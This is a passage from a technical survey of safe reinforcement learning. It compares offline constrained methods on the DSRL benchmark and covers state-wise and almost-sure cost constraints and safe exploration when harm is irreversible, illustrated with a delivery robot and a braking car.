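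Most offline methods are tested on DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues released with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It contains over 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one of the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive, and eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes and includes drones.

Liu and colleagues collected the episodes by training several constrained algorithms on each task under different cost limits and pooling the results. They then removed episodes whose return and cost were too similar to those of many others, to leave a wide mixture ranging from cautious episodes to dangerous ones with high returns. Researchers can also make a dataset harder by thinning it out, deleting episodes within a chosen range of return and cost, or relabeling some dangerous episodes as safe, with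 high returns.

The standard procedure trains a policy on the log alone, then runs it in the simulator. It rescales the policy's return so that 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest returns in the data, and divides the policy's cost by the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if this ratio is at most 1. The procedure repeats these steps for three cost limits and three training runs, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows it.

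The criterion is again an average over episodes, and an unusually large share of the episodes in the data involve harm. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked this on three speed-limit tasks in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* and found that fewer than 3% of the episodes had no cost. A company whose robots work near people would have a much smaller share of harmful episodes in its log.

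### Raising the predicted cost of unseen actions

BCQ-Lag adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ, an offline method that stays close to the data. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the log, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest value under its critic. This limits how far the policy can stray into unseen actions, but it gives no protection in unseen states.

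Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why keeping a policy close to the data can conflict with safety. If half of the logged trips are by reckless drivers, a policy that matches the mixture must often be reckless too. Deleting the reckless trips solves this but also removes the sections where those drivers acted safely and earned high reward. Ideally, the agent would combine the good parts of different trips.

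Their algorithm, CPQ, instead treats unseen actions as unsafe. It has three steps.

1. The cost critic learns from the log as usual, but training also pushes up Q_C for unseen actions in logged states, until it reaches 1.5 times the budget. To recognise unseen actions, CPQ trains a variational autoencoder on the logged ones and checks whether a proposed action has an unusual encoding.
2. The reward critic counts the future return after an action as zero if the action's predicted cost exceeds the budget.
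3. The policy maximises predicted return, again counting it as zero for any action over the budget.

The second step prevents a high-reward but unseen action from raising the estimated value of the steps before it. Zero is a pessimistic value only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

CPQ therefore deals with unseen actions, but only in states that the log contains. The added cost also spreads to logged actions, because a network that learns to predict a high cost for unseen actions tends to predict a higher cost for similar logged ones. Xu and colleagues call the resulting critic "distorted". In early experiments, they found that it worked poorly in an ordinary Lagrangian update, so CPQ uses it only to decide whether an action is over the budget.

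### Learning only from logged actions

Another solution is never to ask the critic about unseen actions during its training. FISOR, an algorithm from 2024 that Keswani and colleagues build on, does this with a different kind of cost critic. The critic predicts the worst violation from a state onwards instead of the total cost. Each state has a hazard of −1 if it is safe and 25 if it violates the constraint, and the target for an action is

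(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max[h(s), V_h(s′)]

where h(s) is the hazard of the current state and V_h(s′) is the lowest future hazard that the agent can achieve from the next state. A state counts as feasible if its V_h is zero or less.

FISOR estimates the lowest hazard using *expectile regression* on the logged actions, because searching over every possible action would bring back the selection error. An expectile minimises squared errors as an ordinary average does, but it weights errors above and below it differently instead of equally, so it moves towards one end of the values without depending on a single extreme.

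Suppose half of the logged actions in a state have a hazard of −1 and half have a hazard of 25. The average is 12. If values below the estimate have a weight of 0.9 and those above it a weight of 0.1, the expectile is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6

The state still counts as infeasible, although half of its logged actions are safe. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the expectile is −0.74 and the state counts as feasible. More extreme weights bring the expectile closer to the value of the best logged action, but they also give more influence to any logged action whose hazard the critic underestimates.

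FISOR then trains its policy to favour logged actions with a high return in feasible states and a low hazard in infeasible ones. It weights each logged action by the exponential of its estimated advantage. Keswani and colleagues point out that this magnifies errors. If an advantage is overestimated by twice the scaling constant in the exponent, the action gets 7.4 times its proper weight. Practical versions cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap get equal weight even if their estimated advantages differ.

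Their own algorithm, FOCAL, keeps the hazard critic and replaces the exponential weights. In a feasible state, it minimises

(distance from the logged action)² − λ_r · predicted return

and in an infeasible state it lowers predicted hazard in the same way. Here λ_r is a step size, not a multiplier that tracks a budget. If predicted return rises by 2 for each unit of change in the action and λ_r is 0.1, the best action is 0.1 units from the logged one. The squared distance stops the policy there even if the critic predicts ever higher returns further out. FOCAL trains a generative model on these targets.

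In use, the model proposes 16 actions. FOCAL discards any with a predicted hazard above zero and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted return. If none remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard. Choosing by predicted values reintroduces some selection error, but only among 16 actions that should resemble the data.

### Results on 26 tasks

Keswani and colleagues compared these methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. Each result is an average over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run. The table lists the rescaled return first, then the cost as a multiple of the limit. Behaviour cloning imitates the whole log.

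| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 1 of 26 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 12 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 of 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 of 26 |

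BCQ-Lag's average return was no lower than imitation's, but it was hardly ever safe. CPQ met the limit on 12 tasks, but its return was zero or negative on all of them, so it had learned to be safe only by not doing the task. FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. Compared with imitating the log, FISOR's return was about a third lower on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and almost half lower on Bullet-Safety-Gym. FOCAL's return was only slightly lower on Safety-Gymnasium and about a quarter lower on Bullet-Safety-Gym. These differences overstate the return lost by staying safe, because imitation earned its return while breaking the limit.

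FOCAL's hazard critic made errors on individual steps despite a good average. On three tasks, Keswani and colleagues examined steps that were later followed by a violation and found that the critic had classified the action taken as safe in 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of cases. Some of these actions may have been safe and followed by a later mistake. Across five tasks, the critic also classified between 9% and 32% of safe steps as unsafe. Keswani and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for individual states.

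They also retrained FOCAL on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost. It had zero cost in tests on all three speed-limit tasks they tried. Its return hardly changed with the HalfCheetah body, but fell from 0.81 to 0.46 with the Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 with the Hopper. The episodes they kept still averaged 10 to 19 unsafe steps, so the critic had plenty of violations to learn from.

### Correcting actions at run time

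*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) also uses expectile regression, but to train a safety filter. It learns a function B that is positive in safe states and negative in states that lead to failure. At run time, another controller proposes an action, and the filter changes it as little as needed to keep B from falling too fast. The filter predicts how an action will change B with a second network, trained on the log to model the system's dynamics.

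In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to drive around a fixed obstacle. The proposed actions came from behaviour cloning, which alone completed 48.9% of episodes safely. With the filter, 98.3% were safe, compared with 95.8% for FISOR. The filter also raised the reward from 20.5 to 54.9, slightly above FISOR's 52.3.

One comparison isolates the effect of unseen actions. When Tayal and colleagues also used the learned dynamics to train B, training could include actions that were not in the log. Safe episodes fell to 94.6% and the reward to 46.4. By contrast, replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones at run time raised safe episodes only to 99.5%.

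V-OCBF thus avoids unseen actions when it trains B. The filter can still select an unseen action at run time, and the action's safety then depends on the dynamics network. V-OCBF does not treat unseen states differently. Tayal and colleagues prove that a safe state leads to another safe state if B and the dynamics are exact, but they acknowledge that the learned versions provide only empirical evidence of safety.

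### Generating the missing violations

All of these methods need examples of harm. When Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, FISOR exceeded the cost limit of 10 on every task, and its average cost was more than ten times that limit. It had met the limit on all 26 tasks in Keswani and colleagues' comparison. Behaviour cloning also failed on every task, with an average cost of about 44 per episode, even though it imitated only safe steps. The remaining data still included states from which a violation was unavoidable, and small errors in imitation can lead to states outside the data.

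Their remedy, PROCO, produces artificial violations from a model of the environment.

1. A large language model receives a description of the task and the constraint, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the real rule. It might, for example, mark a margin around each obstacle as unsafe. PROCO checks the function against up to 100 real unsafe steps and asks for revisions if it misses any or flags too many safe states.
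2. Several networks learn the environment's dynamics from the log.
3. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates short episodes with some random noise in the actions and keeps those that end in a violation.
4. The hazard critic learns from these episodes and the log together. Where the dynamics networks disagree, it uses the most dangerous prediction.

The margin in the strict cost function makes simulated episodes reach a violation sooner, so PROCO can find it in fewer steps. This helps because errors accumulate with each simulated step. Longer simulations reduced safety on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

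With PROCO, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks. Two other offline methods improved from two tasks to eight and from one to 12. FISOR's average return fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but the policies that earned 0.50 broke the limit on every task. A rough comparison with Keswani and colleagues' results may better show how much the missing data reduced returns. When FISOR could learn from real violations, it earned 0.89 within the limit on both the Ant and HalfCheetah speed tasks. With PROCO's artificial violations, it earned 0.52 and 0.48, though the two studies may have scaled their returns differently.

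PROCO covers unseen actions and unseen states that are a few steps from the log. It can't cover a danger that the constraint's description omits or that the dynamics networks never predict. It also isn't completely free of real violations, because it uses 100 examples to check the cost function.

### Spreading out a single stop signal

When the log records only when someone stopped the agent, it is hard to assign cost to the earlier steps. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, train a network to read an episode step by step and predict whether it will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction. If the predictions in a four-step episode that ends in a stop are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the steps receive costs of 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3. The last step receives another 0.1 so that the costs add up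 to 1.

Each episode's total cost is unchanged, so every policy's expected cost is also unchanged. In principle, the constrained problem therefore has the same solution, however poor the network's predictions are. This holds for undiscounted totals, but with discounting, a cost counts for more when it is moved to an earlier step. The change helps the cost critic, which now receives a signal at the step where the danger arose and does not have to propagate it back through many rounds of bootstrapping.

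Gelo and colleagues tested the method, RCI, with BCQ-Lag on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous region. They report roughly a fifth as many violations. On the highway, the return was not significantly lower than that of an agent with no cost constraint, but with so few training runs, the comparison could have missed a moderate loss. RCI also performed better than the alternatives when the stop signals were up to 15 steps early or late.

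RCI improves the labels on logged steps but relies on BCQ-Lag to handle unseen actions and does not address unseen states. The costs it assigns also reflect correlation. If drivers in the log tended to brake just before collisions, RCI could assign part of the collision cost to braking.

### Pessimism at unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses unseen states directly. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, is given 40 human demonstrations of each task, all without violations, and no information about costs. One network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs with the demonstrations. As φ(s) falls, the ordinary reward counts for less and a penalty of −log φ(s) counts for more. The penalty is 0.7 when φ(s) is 0.5 and 4.6 when φ(s) is 0.01.

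For an unfamiliar state, SafeQIL also finds the most similar demonstrated state and discourages any predicted value above that state's value. An agent that has left the demonstrated states can still earn reward by returning to them, so the values favour actions that lead back.

The table compares SafeQIL with the human demonstrators and with SAC, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Each entry gives reward, then cost, per episode.

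| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost on every task, by 30% on PointGoal1 and by more than three quarters on the others, but its reward was at most half of SAC's on each. On three of the four tasks, the people earned more reward than SafeQIL with no violations, so the agent failed to find behaviour that was both safe and higher in reward. The result on CarButton1 is especially uncertain because the cost had a standard deviation of 73 across training runs.

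SafeQIL covers both unseen actions and unseen states, but it is an online method that improves its policy by acting in the environment. The states it learns to avoid include ones it entered during training, and in a real system some of those visits would do damage.

### When caution forbids safe actions

One objection to this pessimism is that unfamiliar actions are often harmless. If every driver in the delivery company's log brakes hard on ice, CPQ would give gentle braking a cost above the budget because it is unseen, although it may well be safer. Drivers who are better at avoiding trouble use a narrower range of actions, so a pessimistic agent trained on their log rules out more. This can be a serious problem, as with CPQ, whose returns were zero or less wherever it met the limit.

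Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the stakes. Suppose an unfamiliar action would gain 1 unit of return if it is safe and lose 100 if it is not. Trying it makes sense only if the probability of harm is below about 1%, and a log with no similar actions rarely provides enough evidence of that. For tyre wear, the possible loss might be 2 instead of 100, and the same caution would be excessive. A penalty based only on an action's unfamiliarity does not account for this difference.

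The results also suggest that a method need not be equally pessimistic about every action outside the data. FOCAL allows small departures from the logged actions and earned more reward than FISOR on two of the three groups of tasks, while both stayed within the limit. Small departures are easier to justify where harm changes gradually with the action. SPiDR's bound relies on a similar assumption about states.

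Penalising unfamiliar actions can also fail to identify a safe one. A robot in an unfamiliar state may have no familiar action available, and even stopping can be dangerous on a busy road. If the delivery robot's log covers only the short road, the ford and the bridge are both unfamiliar, so a penalty on unfamiliarity alone gives the robot no reason to prefer the bridge.

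## Constraints on every state, and constraints that hold with probability one

If a designer does not want the delivery robot to push on in half of its encounters with ice, they can replace the expected-cost budget with a stricter constraint on the cost at each step, from each starting state, or in every episode.

### Five constraints, roughly in order of strength

In the formulas below, cₜ is the cost at step t, C is the total cost of an episode, and V_C(s) is the expected total cost from state s onward. The limit is w for a single step and d for a total. The last column applies each constraint to the delivery robot with a limit of 0.01, assuming ice forms at only one bend, which the robot always reaches at the same step.

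| Constraint | Formula | Encounters with ice in which the robot may push on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ w for every t | half |
| Expected cost from each initial state | V_C(s) ≤ d for every s with ρ(s) > 0 | half |
| Expected largest cost in an episode | E[maxₜ cₜ] ≤ w | half |
| Total cost within budget with probability one | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | none |
| Each step's cost within its limit with probability one | P(cₜ ≤ w) = 1 for every t | none |

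The three constraints on expectations still average over trips with and without ice. Every trip starts at the same depot and has at most one costly step, so they allow exactly what the ordinary budget allowed. The two *almost-sure* constraints, which hold with probability one, rule out pushing on. If the limit d were 1, however, they would let the robot push on every time, because no trip costs more than 1.

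If each step's cost is almost surely at most w, then the expected largest cost is at most w, which in turn implies that every step's expected cost is at most w. Similarly, if the total cost is almost surely at most d, then the expected total from each initial state is at most d, and therefore so is the overall expected total. The converses are false. For example, suppose that one step of a ten-step episode, chosen uniformly at random, costs 1 and the others cost 0. Each step's expected cost is 0.1, but the largest cost in every episode is 1.

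Limits on steps and limits on totals are harder to compare. With a budget of 1 for two steps and a limit of 0.6 on each, costs of 1 and 0 satisfy only the budget, while costs of 0.6 and 0.6 satisfy only the step limits. Wachi and colleagues nevertheless prove that a limit on the total can be rewritten as limits on the steps. They do this by using the remaining budget as the limit for each step:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ, starting from η₀ = d

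Without discounting, if the first step uses 0.4 of a budget of 1, the limit for the second step is 0.6. The limits for an almost-sure constraint therefore depend on what has already happened in the episode. With an expected-cost constraint, the limits are the expected remaining budgets, which depend on the policy. The designer therefore cannot fix either kind of limit in advance.

If the limit is zero, all five constraints are equivalent to an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a zero budget, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. Wagner and colleagues used a zero budget, so their constraint was already an almost-sure constraint. The differences matter when the designer can accept some cost, or when an algorithm brings the average close to zero without reaching it.

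### Feasible states and the largest safe set

From some states, no policy can avoid harm. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that brakes for an obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 m/s per second. From a speed of v, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car has not hit anything and its cost so far is zero, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s.

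Ma and colleagues call a state *feasible* if some policy keeps the expected cost from there within the budget, and *infeasible* otherwise. With a zero budget, the car's feasible states are those in which the obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away.

These states also form the car's largest *safe set*, where a safe set is a set of states that an agent can remain inside forever without failing. When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds the largest safe set. It starts with every state without a violation and removes any state where every available action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set. Each removal may leave other states without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until there is nothing left to remove. For the car, it first removes the states just before impact and then works backwards to longer distances. With a positive budget, a state can be feasible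 without belonging to any safe set, because the budget allows some harm.

A limit on the cost of every step therefore restricts the car well before any cost arises. At 30 metres from the obstacle, its speed must be at most 17.3 m/s. An algorithm that checked only the cost of the next step would detect no violation until impact, so each method below must look further ahead.

### A multiplier for each starting state

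Feasible actor-critic (FAC), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, limits expected cost from each feasible initial state. It replaces the single multiplier λ with a neural network λ(s) and looks for the policy that maximises

E[V(s) − λ(s) · (V_C(s) − d)], with s drawn from the initial states

Training adjusts λ(s) separately for each starting state. Suppose the budget is 10 and two equally likely layouts have expected costs of 2 and 18. The average is 10, so an ordinary Lagrangian method would not change its multiplier. FAC raises the multiplier for the second layout and lowers it for the first.

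Ma and colleagues use λ(s) to identify infeasible states, because it keeps growing in them. In their navigation tests, they treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a threshold they based on the scale of the predicted returns and costs.

FAC was tested on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10% unsafe steps. On the button task, 3 of FAC's 100 test episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 52 to 73 for CPO and two Lagrangian methods. On the goal task, 8 did, compared with 47 to 77. FAC also had the lowest return on both tasks, and its average of about 6% unsafe steps was well below the limit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a lower average rather than from treating each state separately. Training the other methods with a lower limit would have helped test this.

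FAC still averages over everything that can happen after the start. The delivery robot always starts at the depot, so FAC would let it push on half the time. If the starting state included a reliable ice forecast, the robot could push on in only 1% of the trips when ice was forecast.

### Limiting the largest cost

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced, limits the expected largest cost. The largest cost isn't a sum over steps, so methods such as CPO cannot handle it directly. SCPO gets around this by adding the largest cost so far, Mₜ, to the state and counting only increases in it:

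Dₜ = max(cₜ − Mₜ, 0)

If four steps cost 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.5, the largest cost. SCPO can then limit the expected sum of the increases and update the policy much as CPO does. This limit is stricter than a limit on each step's expected cost, as the example with one costly step in ten shows, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a rewriting of that limit.

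If each step costs either 0 or 1, the expected largest cost in an episode is the share of episodes with at least one violation. A limit of 0.01 then allows violations in up to 1% of episodes, however long they last, because staying in a hazard does not increase the largest cost once a robot has entered it.

The increases also make the cost critic harder to train. After the largest cost has occurred, every later increase is zero, so most of the critic's training targets are zero. Zhao and colleagues discard zero targets until these are only as common as nonzero targets. In a test with a simulated drone, this raised the return and brought the cost close to zero.

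Zhao and colleagues compared the methods with the cost limit set to zero, on robots ranging from a point on a plane to a humanoid. SCPO's cost approached zero on most tasks, while CPO, FAC and the other constrained methods did not get as close. On the humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost than several other methods, because its more cautious routes took longer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation, so violations remain possible in deployment.

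*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces ASCPO, which aims for high probability instead. The paper argues that certainty is impractical without a model of the environment, because costs may have no upper bound. ASCPO adds the variance of the largest cost M to its mean:

E[M] + k · Var[M] ≤ w

This ensures that M is at most w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of M under any policy. For example, with k = 10 and ψ = 0.09, the probability is at least 90%.

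The guarantee is weaker when violations are rare. Suppose M is 1 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and ψ is the variance of M, 0.0099. With k = 10, the formula guarantees only about a 50% probability that the limit holds, although it holds in 99% of episodes. Raising k to 100 increases the guarantee to 99%, but then the left side of the constraint is about 1, so the designer would have to set w to 1, a limit that every episode meets.

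### The remaining budget as part of the state

To stay within a budget with probability one, a policy usually has to know how much of the budget is left. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show this with an agent that can go left or right. Each move left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Moving right ends the episode. If total damage must stay within five units with probability one, the best plan is to go left five times and then right.

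A policy that depends only on the state cannot follow this plan, because the state never changes. If it has any chance of going left, it could go left six times in a row, so it must always go right and earn nothing. Under an expected-cost budget of 5, by contrast, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time, which does five units of damage on average but exceeds five in about 33% of episodes.

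*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state as a variable z, which starts at d and is updated in the same way as Wachi and colleagues' η. The agent earns its usual reward until z becomes negative, after which a fixed penalty n replaces the reward at every step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train in this modified environment. A single policy can also learn to handle many budgets if z starts at a different value in each episode.

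Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty n is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite score also solves the almost-sure problem. Training requires a finite penalty, however, so the outcome depends on averages again. If going over budget brings a single penalty of 200 and a risky action adds 1 to the return, the action is worth taking whenever it breaks the budget less than once in 200 times. A higher penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. In a test with a double pendulum, raising n from zero to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. Raising n to 10,000 or more increased that number again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

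Sootla and colleagues modified three algorithms and tested them on a pendulum task and on the harder Safety Gym tasks. On the pendulum task, every test episode stayed within budget with all three algorithms, and they describe these policies as safe with probability one. They trained five policies per algorithm and ran 100 test episodes per policy, so by the rule of three, each algorithm's violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%. On the Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes went over budget. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

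### Learning which actions can do damage

A different approach is to record whether an action can ever lead to damage, without estimating how likely the damage is. In *Assured RL* (2020), Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada do this with a *barrier* B(s, a). It is 0 if the agent can take action a in state s and then avoid damage with probability one. Otherwise it is −∞. The algorithm sets every entry to zero at first and updates it after each step:

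B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − damage) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′)

Damage is 0 or 1. If it is 1, the logarithm is −∞, and the entry stays at −∞ from then on. The last term spreads this value backwards, so when every action in s′ has a barrier of −∞, any action that led to s′ gets one too. In a simplified version of the braking car with finitely many states, collisions would first rule out actions just before impact, then the earlier actions that made impact unavoidable.

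Unlike a cost critic, the barrier does not give rare damage less weight. If an action does damage once in 1,000 attempts, an accurate critic predicts an expected cost of 0.001, but the barrier rules the action out permanently after the first damaging attempt. Until then, the barrier treats the action as safe, even if the agent has never tried it, so the agent learns what is dangerous by doing damage.

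The 2021 paper by Castellano and colleagues extends the idea to positive budgets. For each state and action, it calculates the smallest budget that is enough to stay within the limit with probability one:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage possible (0 or 1) + minₐ′ k(s′, a′)]

The formula uses only which outcomes are possible. If their probabilities are unknown, it is enough to observe every possible outcome at least once. Let μ be the lowest probability of any possible outcome. To observe all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

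(1/μ) · log(2 · states² · actions / δ)

samples of each action in each state. With 100 states, four actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,430 samples for each combination, or 570,000 altogether. If the rarest outcome had a probability of 0.0001, the algorithm would need 100 times as many. Someone must also be able to place the agent in every state and have it try every action there, including the harmful ones. The result is then correct with 95% confidence, although the constraint itself requires probability one.

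### States the policy cannot reach

An almost-sure constraint covers every state that the policy reaches with positive probability, however rare. If the delivery robot had a zero budget and met ice on only one trip in a billion, it would still have to brake whenever it met ice. This corrects the main weakness of constraints on expected cost and tail cost, which allow more dangerous behaviour in rarer situations.

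But like an expected-cost budget, an almost-sure constraint does not limit behaviour in states the policy cannot reach, such as the ford when the robot always takes the short road. If that road closes, the constraint no longer guarantees anything, because its probability applies to the original environment, where the road was open.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey by Zhao, He and colleagues, defines a state-wise constraint as a limit on the cost of every transition in the episodes that a policy produces. Despite its name, such a constraint does not cover states that the policy never reaches.

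To cover unreachable states, the designer has to name them. For a set of states K, the requirement is

P(C ≤ d | the episode starts in s) = 1 for every s in K

If K includes the stream on the long road and d is zero, the policy must use the bridge there, even if it always takes the short road from the depot. K must contain only feasible states, because no policy could satisfy the requirement from an infeasible one, such as a car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres ahead.

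FAC's set of this kind contains only the feasible states in which an episode can start. Ma and colleagues' proof weights the limit in each state by the probability of starting there, so a state where no episode can start has zero weight. The designer could include the stream by starting some training episodes there. The barrier in *Assured RL* has an entry for every state and action, so in principle it covers the ford. But the entry for driving through the ford would remain zero until the robot tried it and did damage.

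### When the functions are learned

The theorems about these constraints usually assume exact solutions, while practical algorithms use learned functions. In FAC, for example, a rare starting state contributes few updates to λ(s), so the network's output there may depend mainly on what it learned from other states. Zhao, He and colleagues describe several methods that use a learned cost critic to replace unsafe actions. They note that errors in the critic weaken the guarantee, and that one of these methods would need a perfect critic for a formal guarantee. The methods with guarantees during training rely on other assumptions, such as known dynamics, an accurate simulator or a safe initial policy.

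Small errors can matter more for these constraints than for an expected-cost budget. If a critic underestimates expected cost by 5%, a policy that appears to use the whole budget exceeds it by only about 5%. But if a learned safe set underestimates the braking car's stopping distance by 5%, it allows 38 metres instead of 40 at 20 m/s, and a car that starts braking at the edge of the set hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. If braking late earns more reward, training will push the policy towards that edge, and the collision could happen on every approach. An extra two metres would prevent it at this speed, but the designer would need to know how large the error could be.

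## Why safety in unvisited states needs prior knowledge

The barrier in *Assured RL* rules out driving through the ford only after the robot has tried it and done damage. If the robot has no information about the ford, from either prior knowledge or experience, no learning algorithm can both guarantee safety and let the robot find out what happens there.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose the robot could be in either of two environments that are identical except for the depth of the ford. In one, the ford is shallow and driving through it saves time, while in the other it is deep enough to destroy the robot. The robot can't learn from experience which environment it is in until it enters the water.

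Let p be the probability that the robot ever enters the ford. Its experience before then has the same distribution in both environments, so p is the same in both. Where the ford is deep, p is also the probability that the robot is destroyed. If the designer requires this probability to be at most δ, the robot can enter the ford with probability at most δ even where it is shallow, and never if δ is zero. This holds for any rule for choosing actions, however much data the robot has from other places.

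*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the harm is permanent, the designer tolerates almost no risk of it, and the agent has no outside information about the untried action. If any one of them is false, the agent may be able to learn.

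### When mistakes can be undone

Ordinary exploration algorithms often favour actions that the agent has rarely tried. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the guarantees for these algorithms usually assume *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, a robot stuck in mud can always get out, and the lost time hardly matters over a long enough run. Other guarantees assume that someone resets the agent after each episode. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible.

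In some guarantees, this assumption is implicit in the measure of success, which compares the agent with the best policy from the state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues observe that, by this measure, an agent in Hell counts as successful because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied exploration when mistakes can be permanent. They considered agents guaranteed, in every environment a computer could simulate, to approach the best behaviour still possible after their past mistakes. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any action it neglects might turn out to be the best one. They proved that, with probability one, any given event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to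 cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, and it doesn't apply to agents with weaker guarantees, which can stop exploring.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel recognize that some mistakes may be irreversible and require the agent to avoid them. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. Its exploration is safe at level 0.8 if a single return policy would then bring it home with probability at least 0.8, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the environment.

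They also show why some simpler definitions fail:

- **Marking individual states or actions as safe.** Suppose a bridge collapses on 10% of crossings. One trip out and back succeeds with probability 0.81, which meets the requirement, but two trips succeed with probability only 0.66. The bridge is the same each time, so safety depends on the whole policy.
- **Requiring only that a way back exists.** If the way home is by the upper road on one map and the lower road on another, and both maps are equally likely, a route certainly exists but the agent doesn't know which to take.
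- **Using the average of the possible environments.** Suppose a gate either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt works half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get home. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting through.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter requirement that is easier to compute. It uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain, so it may reject some safe policies.

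An agent that avoids states it cannot return from still needs prior knowledge. Before entering an unvisited valley, for example, it has to judge whether it could climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel allow the agent's beliefs about different places to be correlated, so that experience on one slope can change what it expects on another.

### When some failures are acceptable

A company with 1,000 robots could pick one at random to try the ford. Each robot's risk of being lost would be at most 0.1%, and the other 999 could use the result. But if the ford were deep, the company would be certain to lose a robot. It might reasonably accept that loss to learn the water's depth, but not if the test could injure a bystander.

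The tolerated risk also has to cover all of training. A 0.1% chance of failure at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) therefore requires the agent to avoid every dangerous action over an arbitrarily long run, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A set of possible models

If harm is permanent and the tolerated risk is close to zero, the agent needs outside information. This can be a list of every state that could follow each action in each state. An action is safe if every state on its list is safe and the list includes the real outcome. For example, if the designer knows that a ford is between 10 and 20 cm deep and that a robot can drive through 30 cm of water, the robot can cross safely on its first attempt.

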